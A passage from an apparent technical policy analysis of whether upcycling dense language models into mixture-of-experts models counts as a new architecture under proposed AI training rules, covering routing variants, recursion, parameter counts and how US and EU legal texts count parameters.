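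| Lineage | Do its weights lack an approved ancestor? | Same | Same | Same |
| Shared parameters | Do the old and new designs need different sets of weights? | Same, read loosely | Unclear | Same |

### Names in papers and software

Researchers sometimes describe dense and MoE models as having different architectures and sometimes as sharing one, even within a single team. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes copying a dense MLP into every expert to "transition from a dense architecture to an MoE architecture". The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also describes extending dense architectures "to MoE model architectures". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), however, says the MoE models in that series "share the same fundamental architecture" as the dense ones. A later paper from outside the team, *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*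 (2026), still describes the Qwen3 family as including "both dense and Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) architectures".

Papers also describe the architecture of Mixtral, the open MoE model from the French company Mistral, in different ways. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write that it has "the same architecture as Mistral 7B, with the difference that" each layer has eight experts. That sentence could support either answer. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) describes Mixtral as built on "the Mistral architecture". *MoFE* (2025) treats "the Mixtral architecture" as a design in its own right, and the researchers assemble several small dense models into it.

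Papers on upcycling mostly treat the converted model's architecture as new. Komatsuzaki and colleagues note that the router "does not exist in the original architecture" and call the result an "upcycled architecture". In *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024), Doubov, Sardana and Chiley of Databricks describe upcycling as turning a dense model into an MoE architecture. They say the original "dense architecture" limits the alternative, further dense training.

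Other papers compare finished models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) calls the choice between dense and MoE an "architectural axis". It reports that the largest internal value was 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3-32B. The experts may not explain the whole gap, because the Qwen3 report lists 48 layers for the MoE model and 64 for the dense one. The activations paper presents the pair as differing only in being dense or MoE, apart from a small difference in total size. Some researchers also distinguish between the architectures of MoE models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) studies two that have similar total and active parameter counts and says they "differ fundamentally in their architectural design".

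*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) derives a formula for how much hidden reasoning a transformer can do. An MLP and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer count the same in the formula, because both process one token at a time with a fixed number of simple steps. But the paper later contrasts MoE models with "dense architectures".

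Software labels are no more consistent. GGUF, a common file format for language models, has a field for the model's architecture, and Mintlify's documentation page *gguf format* gives llama, falcon and gpt2 as examples. The program llama.cpp reads these files and runs the models on ordinary computers. Before it supported MoE layers, its converter stopped with an error at the first expert's matrix in one model. A user in the discussion thread *Trying to quantize. Running into the issue below. Any suggestions?* explained that the program lacked "support for this architecture".

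The developers then added that support in *llama : add Mixtral support* (llama.cpp), and their notes include both "support Mixtral as LLAMA arch" and "update graph to support MoE". A Mixtral file could therefore have the same label as a dense Llama file, even though the program performed new operations to run it. *Allow conversion of Llama / Mistral HF models* (pcuenca, 2024) later put Llama, Mistral and Mixtral under one entry in a conversion script. But *llama : add IBM Granite MoE architecture* (Goodhart) added IBM's MoE models to the same program under a new label, granitemoe, separate from the one for IBM's dense models.

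A rule based on labels would also be easy to evade, because the developer chooses the label. Looking at the code is better, but programmers can write the same computation in many ways. The code of Ollama, another program for running models, defines Mixtral as the Llama model plus the number of experts and the number each token uses. A new label or source file is a reason for an inspector to look more closely, but it doesn't show what has changed.

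### New operations

Neural architecture search, the field in which programs design models automatically, has more formal definitions. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, state the basic problem as choosing the architecture a that minimizes

L(w*(a), a)

Here L is the model's error on data it did not train on, and w*(a) is the weights that training finds for architecture a. The architecture and the weights are separate inputs. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so it can't produce a new architecture under this definition.

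Researchers in the field usually represent an architecture as a graph. In *GraphPNAS* (2022), each node is an operation, such as multiplying by a matrix, and each arrow shows that one operation's output goes into another. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also uses such graphs to define architectures. The number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of nodes. With D kinds of operation and N nodes, there are D^N × 2^(N(N−1)/2) graphs, so two kinds of operation and three nodes give 64.

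In the graph of a dense transformer, each MLP is a short chain of operations. Conversion replaces this chain with a router, an expert-selection step, several parallel copies of the chain, and a weighted sum. The graph changes when the developer makes these copies, and further training doesn't change its nodes.

Most of these added operations already appear in attention, which multiplies by matrices, applies softmax and adds up vectors with weights that depend on the tokens. The selection step is new, because each token's vector now determines which matrices process it. To support Mixtral, llama.cpp's developers had to extend an operation that multiplies by whichever matrix an index points to. An inspector who finds that the graph is new can therefore cite the selection step as the reason.

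Taken literally, the test would count a model with one extra block as a new architecture. White and colleagues point out that a search that varies only a model's depth, width and input resolution might be called hyperparameter tuning instead of architecture search. Even so, their survey includes a search over GPT-style models that varies the number of layers, the number of attention heads and various widths. To avoid treating every change of size as a new architecture, a rule would have to consider only whether the model has new kinds of operation or connection, and ignore how many it has of each.

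### Why equal outputs are the wrong test

Comparing outputs doesn't work as a test of architecture. A developer might use it to argue that the fresh conversion can't have a new architecture, because it returns exactly what the dense model returned. But if different outputs meant a new architecture, the control, which is the fine-tuned dense model, would have one, because fine-tuning changes the outputs, usually from the first step. So would a second dense model trained with the same code from different random starting values.

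Allowing small differences doesn't help much, because the inspector would then measure how much training had changed the model. A long fine-tuning run can change a dense model more than a short run changes a converted one.

The test also passes things that it should catch. Suppose a developer adds a new component M to a layer and multiplies its output by a number α:

y = E(x) + α M(x)

If α starts at zero, the model's outputs don't change, whatever M is. M could be one of the hidden memories or loops that a readability rule would restrict. Training can then raise α and bring M into use. Large increases in size can also leave the outputs unchanged at first. Komatsuzaki and colleagues mention Net2Net, a 2015 technique that makes a trained model deeper or wider while initially preserving its function.

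The test could be kept as an exemption, so that a change needs no approval while it leaves the outputs the same. This exemption would be harmless but nearly useless, because a newly converted model takes more memory than the dense model and gives identical answers. A developer therefore has little reason to make one except to train it, and the exemption would lapse soon after training began.

### What training could now produce

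An architecture allows many functions, one for each possible setting of its weights. The dense model and the newly converted model compute the same function, but their architectures may allow different sets of functions. The reachable-functions test compares these sets.

The converted design can represent every function that the dense design can, since training could in principle leave all the experts identical. It can also represent others. Suppose a token's vector has just two entries, a and b, and the router picks one expert, the first if a is larger and the second if b is larger. The first expert returns a and the second returns −b. With b fixed at 1, the output jumps from −1 to about 1 as a rises past 1, because the router switches experts. A dense MLP with the usual choices of σ changes its output continuously, so it can't represent this function exactly, however large it is.

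Under this test, both conversions therefore produce a new architecture, but fine-tuning does not, because it changes the model's weights without changing its set of possible functions. Conversion by splitting also produces a new architecture, even though a split model that skips some slices usually can't represent every function that the full MLP could.

This verdict is weaker than it looks, because a dense MLP can use a very steep slope to approximate a jump. If the inspector accepts close approximations and allows a dense model of any size, the dense design can do nearly everything the MoE design can, and the conversion no longer counts as new. If the inspector holds the size fixed, the conversion is new even when approximations count, but so is a dense model with a slightly wider MLP, since the extra width also allows new functions. The rule's writers would have to specify which comparison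 applies. They would also have to accept that the test concerns what training could produce, which may differ greatly from what a particular run produces.

### Inherited weights and shared weights

Under the lineage test, a model keeps its architecture if its weights come from an approved model. The fresh conversion passes easily, since everything except the router is copied from the original model. The trained conversion also passes, because its weights still come from that model, however far training moves the experts from the original MLP.

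A converted model can be constrained by choices made for the dense model it came from. Partly for this reason, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained their MoE model, OLMoE, from scratch. Their earlier dense model lacked QK-Norm, a normalisation step inside attention that makes training more stable, and its random starting values also hurt stability. They could perhaps have added QK-Norm to a converted model, but they could not have changed the starting values the dense model had been trained from.

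Still, lineage depends on a particular model's history, so a dense model with an approved design fails the test if its developer trains it from scratch, because it inherits no weights. The test would also pass a model with a hidden loop if the developer added the loop to an approved ancestor. A merged model with separately trained experts can have four parents, so the rule would also have to cover cases where only three of them have approval.

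The shared-parameters test comes from a 2026 LessWrong post about a different problem. *Your novel architecture should be parameter-compatible with standard architectures* advises researchers who hope that AI companies will adopt safer or more interpretable designs. It suggests that the standard design F and the novel design G should share the same weights P, so that a developer can compute either F(P, x) or G(P, x), during training or afterwards.

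The post's example is a change to a gated MLP. The standard version computes two vectors, Wx and Vx, applies a nonlinear function to the second, and multiplies the two entry by entry. The new version uses the same W and V but leaves out the nonlinear function, which makes the layer easier to analyse mathematically. If an entry is 3 in Wx and 2 in Vx, the standard version gives about 5.3 with a common choice of function, and the new version gives 6. According to the post, researchers have used fine-tuning to convert a trained model from the standard version to the new one with only a small increase in loss.

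The test is awkward to apply to conversion because the MoE model has more weights than the dense design can hold. If the dense design may ignore the router and seven of the eight experts in each layer, it can run on the model's weights right after conversion and give the same outputs. After long training, it can still load one expert per layer, but the results will probably be worse because the rest of the model has adapted to mixtures of different experts. The post calls for designs that developers can switch between "gracefully", so the inspector would have to decide how large a drop in quality to allow.

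A more basic problem with this criterion is that different architectures can share the same weights. The post calls G a novel architecture even when it shares all its weights with F. White and colleagues also describe neural architecture search methods that share weights among different architectures to avoid training each one separately. A model that runs its blocks twice before it emits a token can use the same weights as one that runs them once, so a hidden loop can also pass the test.

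### A dense model as a mixture of one expert

Suppose a mixture-of-experts layer has a single expert E. The softmax of a single score is always one, so the layer returns 1 × E(x) = E(x). The developer can therefore delete the router without changing any output. This leaves an ordinary MLP layer, so a dense model is an MoE model with one expert. Komatsuzaki and colleagues similarly write that a single "expert" processed each token in the dense model when they explain why they normalised the router's weights.

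The relation doesn't hold in the other direction, because no setting of a dense model gives it several experts and a step that selects among them. A developer could put all eight experts side by side in one very wide dense MLP, but that MLP would use all of them on every token.

This matters for how officials write a list of approved architectures. If they approve transformers with mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers and any number of experts, including one, they also approve dense transformers, and a developer may convert a model in either direction. If they approve only dense transformers, the list excludes every MoE model with more than one expert. MoE models were common before MIRI published its draft, so its Whitelist would probably include them. The converted model would then have a listed architecture even if that architecture differs from its dense parent's. Officials would still have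 to decide how much the two differ if a rule limited how far a model may depart from its parent, as a rule meant to preserve safety evidence might.

### The arguments for and against

The case that conversion creates a new architecture takes three premises:

1. An architecture is the plan of a model's operations and the shapes of its parameter arrays. The learned values are not part of it.
2. Conversion adds an operation that the dense model lacked, the selection of experts, along with new arrays for the router and the extra experts.
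3. A model whose plan includes a new kind of operation has a new architecture.

It follows that the converted model has a new architecture from the moment the developer makes the copies.

The strongest objection is to the third premise, since what counts as a new kind of operation depends on how finely one describes the plan. If the plan of a block is "attention, then a layer that processes each token separately", both models fit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the block at roughly this level in their formula, which works for their purpose but is too coarse for a general rule. A layer that ran its MLP a thousand times in a loop would also process each token separately, but few people would say that it left the architecture unchanged. The premise holds if the rule specifies which operations it distinguishes, although that list would be hard to draft.

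The case that conversion does not create a new architecture starts from the one-expert result:

1. A dense model is an MoE model with one expert.
2. Conversion therefore changes two numbers, for instance from one expert to eight and from one active expert to two.
3. Changing a number within a design does not create a new architecture, just as adding a layer does not.

*Mixtral of Experts* gives this argument some support. Its architecture table lists the number of experts and the number active per token alongside the number of layers and the length of the vectors. The paper also calls the number of active experts a hyperparameter.

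But the third premise covers too many changes. An ordinary transformer is also a looped transformer that makes one pass through its blocks, so going from one pass to two would only change a number. In the earlier example, raising α from zero also only changes a number, yet it brings an entirely new component into use. With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost any two designs as settings of some larger design. The argument shows that dense and MoE models belong to one family, but not whether officials approved the whole family or only its dense member. If they approved only the dense member, the case for calling the conversion new is stronger than the case against.

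### When the architecture changes

The tests also differ on when the architecture changes, and an inspector who enforces a rule needs a date. The computation-graph and reachable-functions tests place the change at the moment the developer makes the copies. The function test places it at about the first step of further training, though the same is true of the fine-tuned dense model. The name test places it whenever someone edits the label. The shared-parameters test shows a gradual change with no clear boundary, and the lineage test shows no change.

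The verdicts of the computation-graph, reachable-functions and lineage tests therefore don't change with how long the converted model has trained. The lineage verdict is stable only because the test excludes everything a developer adds to an inherited model. The reachable-functions verdict is stable once the rule specifies the size of the dense model and the accuracy of the comparison, but the test doesn't measure whether training brings the model close to any of the new functions.

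The computation graph is the easiest of the three to check. An inspector can read it from the code before a training run begins. Similarly, the calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built for their depth estimates needs only a model's architecture and no trained weights. But if the test considers only kinds of operation, it ignores size, data and training methods. A dense model with a hundred times as many parameters would still have the original's architecture. Conversion would count as creating a new architecture even before it had changed any of the model's outputs.

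## Changes to the number of experts and to routing

Suppose officials approve mixture-of-experts (MoE) models as an architecture. A developer can then change such a model in many ways and still describe the result as a mixture of experts, so an inspector also has to decide which changes are settings and which are redesigns. Here are eight changes, in rough order from setting to redesign:

| Change | Weights | Computation per token | Code |
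|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active experts at run time | Unchanged | Rises or falls with k | One number |
| Balancing method in training | Same shapes, plus one number per expert in some methods | Unchanged | Training code, sometimes also the selection step |
| Number of experts | More or fewer expert matrices, larger or smaller router | Nearly unchanged if k stays fixed | One number |
| Many small experts in place of a few large ones | Same total in smaller matrices, larger router | Nearly unchanged | Three numbers (count, size and k) |
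| Experts that are always on | Same matrices, smaller router | Unchanged if they replace routed experts | A path around the router |
| Experts that do nothing | Larger router | Varies between tokens | A step that skips them |
| Experts choosing tokens | Same shapes | Varies between tokens and depends on other tokens | A new selection step |
| Repeated passes through the same layers | Fewer matrices for the same depth, plus a router for the passes | Varies with the number of passes | A loop |

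### More or fewer active experts at run time

The value of k is set in the model's configuration, and whoever runs the model can edit it. In the earlier example with softmax weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raising k from 2 to 4 makes the layer mix all four experts in those proportions instead of only the top two. The stored parameters stay the same, but the layer does twice as much expert computation and returns a different vector.

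Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, measured the effect on three open MoE models. They fine-tuned each one on 50,000 examples at its usual k, then ran it with half and with twice as many routed experts. They also repeated the fine-tuning with their own method, elastic training. At each step it trains a random selection from a larger pool of high-scoring experts, so the training covers more combinations of experts. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

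| Model | Ordinary training, half k | Usual k | Double k | Elastic training, half k | Usual k | Double k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 35.31 | 41.35 | 41.09 | 37.81 | 41.97 | 43.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 47.18 | 51.07 | 50.94 | 50.13 | 52.78 | 54.19 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 69.64 | 71.60 | 70.96 | 70.45 | 71.75 | 72.93 |

Doubling k in these three models lowered scores by less than a point, although Gu and colleagues write that performance "degrades rapidly" above the usual k. Halving k lowered scores by about two to six points. After elastic training, doubling k raised scores by more than a point.

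Larger cuts to k, the number of experts used per token, lower accuracy more. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes a model with 20 billion parameters and 96 experts. After training at k = 4, it scored 53.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 41.5% when run at k = 1. When training instead varied k between one and six, separately in each layer, the model scored 51.7% with one expert and 53.6% with six.

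MIRI's draft seems to leave changes to k at run time unrestricted. Its definition of methods excludes those that don't change a trained model's parameters, and its Whitelist applies only to training runs. A lawyer could object that the list of methods begins with AI architectures and that k is part of the architecture, but the exclusion would probably prevail because it is more specific than the list. The definition does cover the choice of k for a training run, because k then affects what the parameters become.

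This outcome is reasonable for models with ordinary training, since they gain nothing from a higher k. The draft also exempts prompting, and a prompt that asks for longer written reasoning likewise increases the computation per answer without changing any parameter. A higher k also doesn't hide more reasoning, because the extra experts process the same vector in parallel and the token still goes through the same number of layers.

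Elastic training weakens this defence, because it lets a model benefit from more experts than it used in training. It changes parameters, so it is a method under the definition, but the runs are far below the 10²² FLOP at which inspectors start checking techniques. If each of the 50,000 examples had a thousand tokens, four passes over them with three billion active parameters would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer could do the elastic training unchecked and then raise k, which the draft doesn't count as a method. The loophole is small, because the gain is about a point, and officials could close it by approving a range of k together with the model.

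### Changes that affect only training

The usual load-balancing penalty is part of the training loss and adds no separate array to the finished model. Another balancing method gives each expert a bias, a small number that the training program lowers when the expert gets too many tokens and raises when it gets too few. Suppose experts A and B have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and A is overloaded. A bias of −0.2 lowers A's selection score to 0.4, so the token goes to B. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses biases of this kind. The biases stay in the finished model as an extra array with one entry per expert. An inspector who counted every new array as a new architecture would have to count this one, and few engineers would accept that classification.

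The developer can also vary k during training and then run the model at a fixed k. In ordinary top-8 training, the expert that the router ranks ninth for a token is not trained on that token, even if its score is almost equal to the eighth expert's. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws k at random for each token and layer. In the paper's best version, k ranges from 6 to 10 and averages 8, so the expected amount of computation stays the same. By the paper's formula, the ninth expert is used about 35% of the time and the tenth about 12%.

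They trained small models this way from scratch on 26 billion tokens, each with 1.42 billion total parameters and 365 million active. At k = 8, the model trained with varied k had a loss of 2.6085, compared with 2.6465 for ordinary training, and averaged 42.9% over eleven benchmarks, compared with 41.3%. In fine-tuning, the method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average over nine benchmarks from 56.4 to 58.4. About three-quarters of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark, on which the score rose by 14 points, so the improvement is less general than the average suggests.

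The two finished models in each comparison have the same arrays, operations and k, so an inspector who compared their architectures would find no difference. MIRI's draft would still cover the method as a training algorithm, and an inspector could find it in the training code.

### The number and size of experts

Adding experts to a layer adds matrices of the same shape and more scores for the router to compute. If k stays the same, the computation per token barely changes. In an existing model, the developer has to choose initial values for the new matrices, and this can cause an initial drop in quality, as in upcycling. Komatsuzaki and colleagues report that their models recovered from this drop with enough further training, and that more experts usually gave better results.

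To study the effect, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models from scratch at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In one set of experiments they kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and varied the total number from 2 to 256, so the share of active experts ranged from 100%, which they treat as a dense model, down to 0.8%. At every compute budget they tested, between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a smaller active share gave a lower loss, and 0.8% gave the lowest.

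To check their predictions at larger scale, they trained an MoE model called Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They used the same trillion tokens for both. The MoE model ended with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the computation. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense model's about 3.7 × 10²². Under MIRI's draft, the dense run would need approval and monitoring, while the MoE run would need neither. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of experts, because Ling-mini-beta also uses small experts, and two MoE models would differ by less than these two do. But it shows how much a developer can gain from changes that each count as "only a setting".

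Work at Amazon by Sarkar and colleagues supports the main finding. They fitted a formula for loss to MoE models with up to 79 billion total parameters. With training FLOP held fixed, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the highest sparsity their data covered, where 98.5% of the parameters are inactive for any one token. An intermediate sparsity was best only when they took hardware into account. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes less useful computation in the same time. For four servers running for five days, the best sparsity had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the highest sparsity. The limit on sparsity therefore comes from the hardware and may change as hardware improves.

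According to *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), the best learning rate and batch size shift with the share of active experts, so a comparison that uses the same settings for every model may favour one of them. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), derives a best value of k that depends only logarithmically on the total number of experts. If this is right, a developer who adds many experts has little reason to raise k much.

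Expert size matters less, and shrinking the experts helps only up to a point. Tian and colleagues went from 64 experts to 512, shrinking each one in proportion and raising k to match, which kept the total and active parameter counts about the same. The loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest when each expert's intermediate vector was about a sixth as long as the token's vector. When the router balanced its load poorly, the best expert size was larger.

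### Always-on and idle experts

Many recent MoE layers include a shared expert, which processes every token without going through the router:

y = S(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

The shared expert S has the same kind of matrices as the others, and an engineer could describe it as an ordinary dense MLP that runs alongside the MoE layer. Tian and colleagues replaced routed experts with shared ones while keeping the number of active experts constant. Having no shared expert was usually slightly worse than having a few, and having many was worse still. They recommend exactly one for large training runs. They found that the best proportion of shared experts falls from 16.7% of the active experts to 8.3% as the compute budget grows. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead finds that the best proportion doesn't depend on the size of the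 model or the amount of data. Both papers find an optimum, but Tian and colleagues report that the proportion of shared experts matters much less than the active share.

An idle expert does no computation and typically returns zero. With eight real experts, eight idle ones and k = 4, a token may use from zero to four real experts, so the model can do less computation on easy tokens. Chai and colleagues classify such designs as changes to the model's structure. A good argument against this is that an expert that returns zero is an ordinary expert whose second matrix contains only zeros, so an MoE model with enough experts can already represent it. The new code only skips unnecessary multiplication.

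Gu and colleagues tested AdaMoE, a method that uses idle experts, on a Llama model with 32 small added experts per layer. With an average of 2.2 active experts, it scored 47.2, compared with 47.9 for ordinary routing with two. With an average of 4.2, it scored 48.5, compared with 48.1 for ordinary routing with four. These gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

### When experts choose the tokens

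Expert choice reverses top-k routing: each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. If n tokens pass through a layer with E experts, each expert takes C × n / E of them, where the developer sets C. With 1,024 tokens, 32 experts and C = 2, every expert takes 64 tokens. The load is always even, without a penalty or bias. In this example, a token gets two experts on average, but some get more and others get none.

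This causes a problem in text generation because a token now competes with the tokens after it. During training, the program has the whole text and runs all its tokens through the layer together. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens out of four, and their scores in order are 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The expert takes the first and third tokens. If the third had scored 0.4, the expert would have taken the second token instead. Whether the expert takes the second token therefore gives the model information about the third, which it is supposed to predict at that point.

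When the finished model writes text, the third token doesn't exist yet, so the model lacks information it could rely on in training. The formula also stops making sense, because with one new token at a time, 32 experts and C = 2, it assigns each expert a sixteenth of a token.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted T5, a language model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. The encoder has the complete input both in training and in use, so expert choice works the same way in both. The decoder trains on complete texts but generates one token at a time in use, so expert choice would work differently in the two. They therefore used expert choice in the encoder and top-k routing with k = 2 in the decoder. In their vision models, which also receive the whole input at once, a form of top-k routing performed as well as expert choice after the same number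 of training steps but ran slightly slower.

Switching between top-k and expert-choice routing leaves the shapes of all the weights unchanged, and both produce mixture-of-experts layers. But expert choice adds a connection between tokens that bypasses attention. In a text generator, attention lets a token use only the tokens before it, whereas this connection can let later tokens affect earlier ones. Top-k routing can also create such a connection when each expert has a limited buffer and some tokens don't fit. An inspector can check for both cases by changing the last word of a text and seeing whether a layer's output for the earlier words changes.

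### Repeated passes through the same layers

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose router decides how many times each token goes through the same layers. For example, instead of nine different blocks, the model might have three that each token goes through one to three times. The paper calls each pass an "expert", and the router can use either expert choice or token choice. But every pass uses the same weights, whereas an MoE layer chooses among different ones.

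With expert choice, all tokens take the first of three passes, the highest-scoring two-thirds take the second, and a third take the last. To handle the problem of later tokens, Bae and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens toward one and the others toward zero. The finished model can then select a token using only that token's score. With token choice, the router sets each token's number of passes at the start.

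They trained several versions with 1.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each:

| Model | Different parameters (without embeddings) | Loss | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Up to two passes, expert choice | 167 million | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Up to three passes, expert choice | 118 million | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Up to three passes, token choice | 118 million | 2.916 | 40.0% |

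The models with expert choice had far fewer parameters than the ordinary transformer but did about as well, partly because tokens that stop early save computation, which allowed training on more text. The choice of routing method made a larger difference than the repeated passes. In a separate comparison of models with token choice, making the balancing penalty ten times weaker lowered the loss from 3.02 to 2.91.

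In these experiments, a token goes through no more layers than it would in the ordinary transformer, despite the repeated passes. Three passes through three blocks make nine steps, the same as one pass through nine blocks, and many tokens stop earlier. An engineer could write out the loop as an ordinary nine-block transformer in which some blocks share weights and tokens may skip blocks. For a rule meant to keep reasoning readable, such a model is no worse than the transformer it replaces.

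The trouble is that a developer can easily increase the number of passes. If the developer allows thirty passes instead of three, a token can go through ninety blocks before the model produces any text, while the number of stored parameters hardly changes. Bae and colleagues present the design as a framework for non-verbal thinking and write that it allows computation "beyond the model's physical depth". Raising k from 3 to 30 in an MoE layer would also require much more computation, but the added computation would run in parallel within the same layer. Both changes alter a single number that controls routing, but only the number of passes affects opaque serial depth, the longest chain of unreadable computation.

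The evidence that more passes would help is limited. Predictions improved with each successive pass in models that allowed two, three or four, but Bae and colleagues report no results for many more passes than a model had used in training. Models with a higher maximum also did worse overall, because they had fewer distinct weights. These results give some reason to expect developers to adopt very deep versions slowly, but they don't make the maximum number of passes a harmless setting.

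### Where to draw the line

The rules could defensibly treat a change as a setting if it adds no new way for tokens to affect one another and no path that takes a token back through layers it has already used. Settings would then include the number, size and balancing of experts, the use of shared or idle experts, and the value of k. Expert choice in a text generator would be a redesign, at least during training, and so would repeated passes. An inspector can apply this test to the code, and it is consistent with the computation-graph test, which checks for new kinds of operation or connection. Officials who approve a model with repeated passes should also set a maximum number of passes, because once the loop is approved, an increase looks like any other change to a setting.

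This line works well for a readability rule but poorly for a capability rule. Repeated passes count as a redesign, although the best version improved average accuracy by less than a point at equal compute. Most of the sevenfold saving that Tian and colleagues predicted and then found comes from the share of active experts in combination with expert size, yet that share counts as a setting. A rule meant to limit capability would therefore have to approve both a list of designs and ranges for the important settings, starting with the share of active experts. It would also need to cover the training code, since varying k during training improved a model without changing its architecture.

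## Total and active parameters in rules written in parameters

A limit on the share of active experts would be a fairly technical rule, and officials may prefer to limit the number of parameters. For a dense model this number is unambiguous, but an MoE model has two. Let S be the number of parameters that every token uses: attention, embeddings, normalisation, routers and any MLPs that the developer did not convert. Let E be the number of parameters in one expert, added up over all the converted layers. A model with n experts per layer, of which k are active, then has

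total parameters = S + n × E

active parameters = S + k × E

A dense model has n = k = 1, so its total and active parameter counts are equal. The two main ways of converting a dense model are copying, which raises n and leaves E unchanged, and splitting, which raises n and shrinks E by the same factor.

### Four versions of one model

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of Mistral's small dense model, which are enough to work out both counts. The model has 32 blocks and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each block's MLP has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 entries, or 176 million parameters per block and 5.64 billion across all 32. The attention layers hold 1.34 billion. The tables that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors back into scores for tokens, hold another 0.26 billion. So S is about 1.6 billion, E is 5.64 billion, and the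 model has 7.2 billion parameters.

If a developer makes eight copies of every MLP, the total becomes 1.6 + 8 × 5.64 = 46.7 billion parameters. With two experts active, each token uses 1.6 + 2 × 5.64 = 12.9 billion parameters. With one active, it uses 7.2 billion, the same as the original model. If the developer instead splits every MLP into eight slices and lets each token use two, the total stays at 7.2 billion and the active count falls to 1.6 + 2 × 0.70 = 3.0 billion.

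The counts for eight copies with two active are those Jiang and colleagues gave in their announcement of Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral also has the same number of blocks, vector length and MLP size as Mistral 7B. This fits reports that Mistral made Mixtral by upcycling its dense model, but the company has not confirmed them. A model trained from scratch with these settings would have the same counts.

The name "Mixtral 8x7B" makes the model's total parameter count easy to get wrong. A news article, Maginative's *Mistral Unveils Mixtral 8x7B*, gave the total as 56 billion, eight times seven billion. Eight separate copies of Mistral 7B would have about 58 billion parameters, but Mixtral's experts share one set of attention layers and embeddings. Multiplying by eight counts those 1.6 billion shared parameters eight times instead of once.

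Now suppose that a rule forbids models above 10 billion parameters:

| Model | Total | Active | Cap on total | Cap on active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, dense | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion | Allowed | Allowed |
| Eight copies, two active | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Eight copies, one active | 46.7 billion | 7.2 billion | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Eight slices, two active | 7.2 billion | 3.0 billion | Allowed | Allowed |

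Right after conversion, if the router's weights sum to one, the first three models give the same output for every input, but a cap on total parameters allows only one of them. Even two copies would exceed the cap, with a total of 12.9 billion parameters. Under a cap on active parameters, the number of copies doesn't matter. A developer could make 256 copies, for a total of about 1.4 trillion parameters, and still comply if k = 1.

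Splitting a model's MLPs into experts can bring it under a cap on active parameters, but not under a cap on total parameters. Suppose the cap is 10 billion active parameters. A dense model with 5 billion shared parameters and 15 billion in its MLPs has twice that many. If the developer cuts the MLPs into eight slices and uses two for each token, the model has 8.75 billion active parameters and falls under the cap.

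A developer can also choose how many layers to convert. In the original upcycling recipe, half of the MLP layers become MoE layers by default. For Mistral 7B with eight experts and two active, converting half means 16 layers and gives 10.06 billion active parameters, just over the cap. Converting 15 layers gives 9.88 billion.

Whoever runs the model can then change the active count again by editing k. A model that meets a cap on active parameters at k = 1, with 7.2 billion, can run at k = 2 with 12.9 billion. A rule that caps active parameters therefore has to specify k and find a way to enforce it. A cap on total parameters avoids this problem because editing k doesn't change the total.

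### The wording of American and European texts

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" and meets several other conditions, such as high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order didn't specify total or active parameters. The word "contains" favours the total, because a model contains all its parameters whether or not it uses them on a given token. Mixtral was large enough on that reading. It would be a doubtful case if only its 12.9 billion active parameters counted, since "tens of billions" suggests at least twenty. The question no longer has any legal effect in the United States, because another order rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

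The EU's AI Act is still in force, and its Recital 98 says that models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as having significant generality. Generality is part of the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, and providers have to document such models. The recital doesn't specify whether it means total or active parameters either.

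Jiang and colleagues upcycled Alibaba's two Marco-MoE models from a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters. One has 8 billion total parameters and 0.6 billion active, and the other has 17.3 billion total and 0.86 billion active. Both are far above the recital's figure of one billion by total parameters but below it by active parameters, as the dense model was.
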